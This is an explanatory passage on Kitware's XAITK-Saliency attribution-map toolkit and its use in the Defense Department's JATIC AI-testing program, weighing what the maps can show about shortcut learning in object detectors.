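The US Defense Department's testers have software for making attribution maps. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source package from the software company Kitware. Its methods, which include D-RISE, all work by altering parts of the image. The paper's sample code uses only 500 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, so a cell in a 640 by 512 frame would cover 80 by 64 pixels.

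Hu and colleagues motivate the package by imagining two aircraft detectors. One recognizes wings and engines, while the other has learned to recognize the shadow that a particular aircraft casts. Both score well on familiar images, but Hu and colleagues suggest that maps might reveal the second detector's reliance on the shadow.

To test the idea, they compared two real detectors on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images. Their average precision was 30.8 and 25.9 percent. On sample images, the maps suggested that one detector focused on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other on their torsos. But neither detector was known to use a shortcut, so the comparison can't show that maps would reveal one like the aircraft shadow. They also didn't test whether hiding the roads or pavements caused more misses.

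Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* calls the toolkit an essential component of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs JATIC, which develops software for testing AI models across the department. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* lists JATIC among its official resources. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue the work. The company is also exploring the use of maps to explain failures found in robustness tests.

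Sources differ in how much they claim for the maps. XAITK's *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI* says they highlight regions "somehow significant to the AI" and acknowledges that methods without access to the network's interior give only an indirect view of it. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* says the toolkit can "explore, quantify, and monitor" a network's behavior. Hu and colleagues write that maps may play a critical role in verifying AI models but can also mislead.

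OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, a guide to the software, lists XAITK for evaluating models and DataEval for finding correlations in a dataset that may lead to shortcut learning. It lists neither a background-only control nor an empty-scene test. Testers can run the empty-scene test without attribution software if someone has photographed the sites with no vehicles there.
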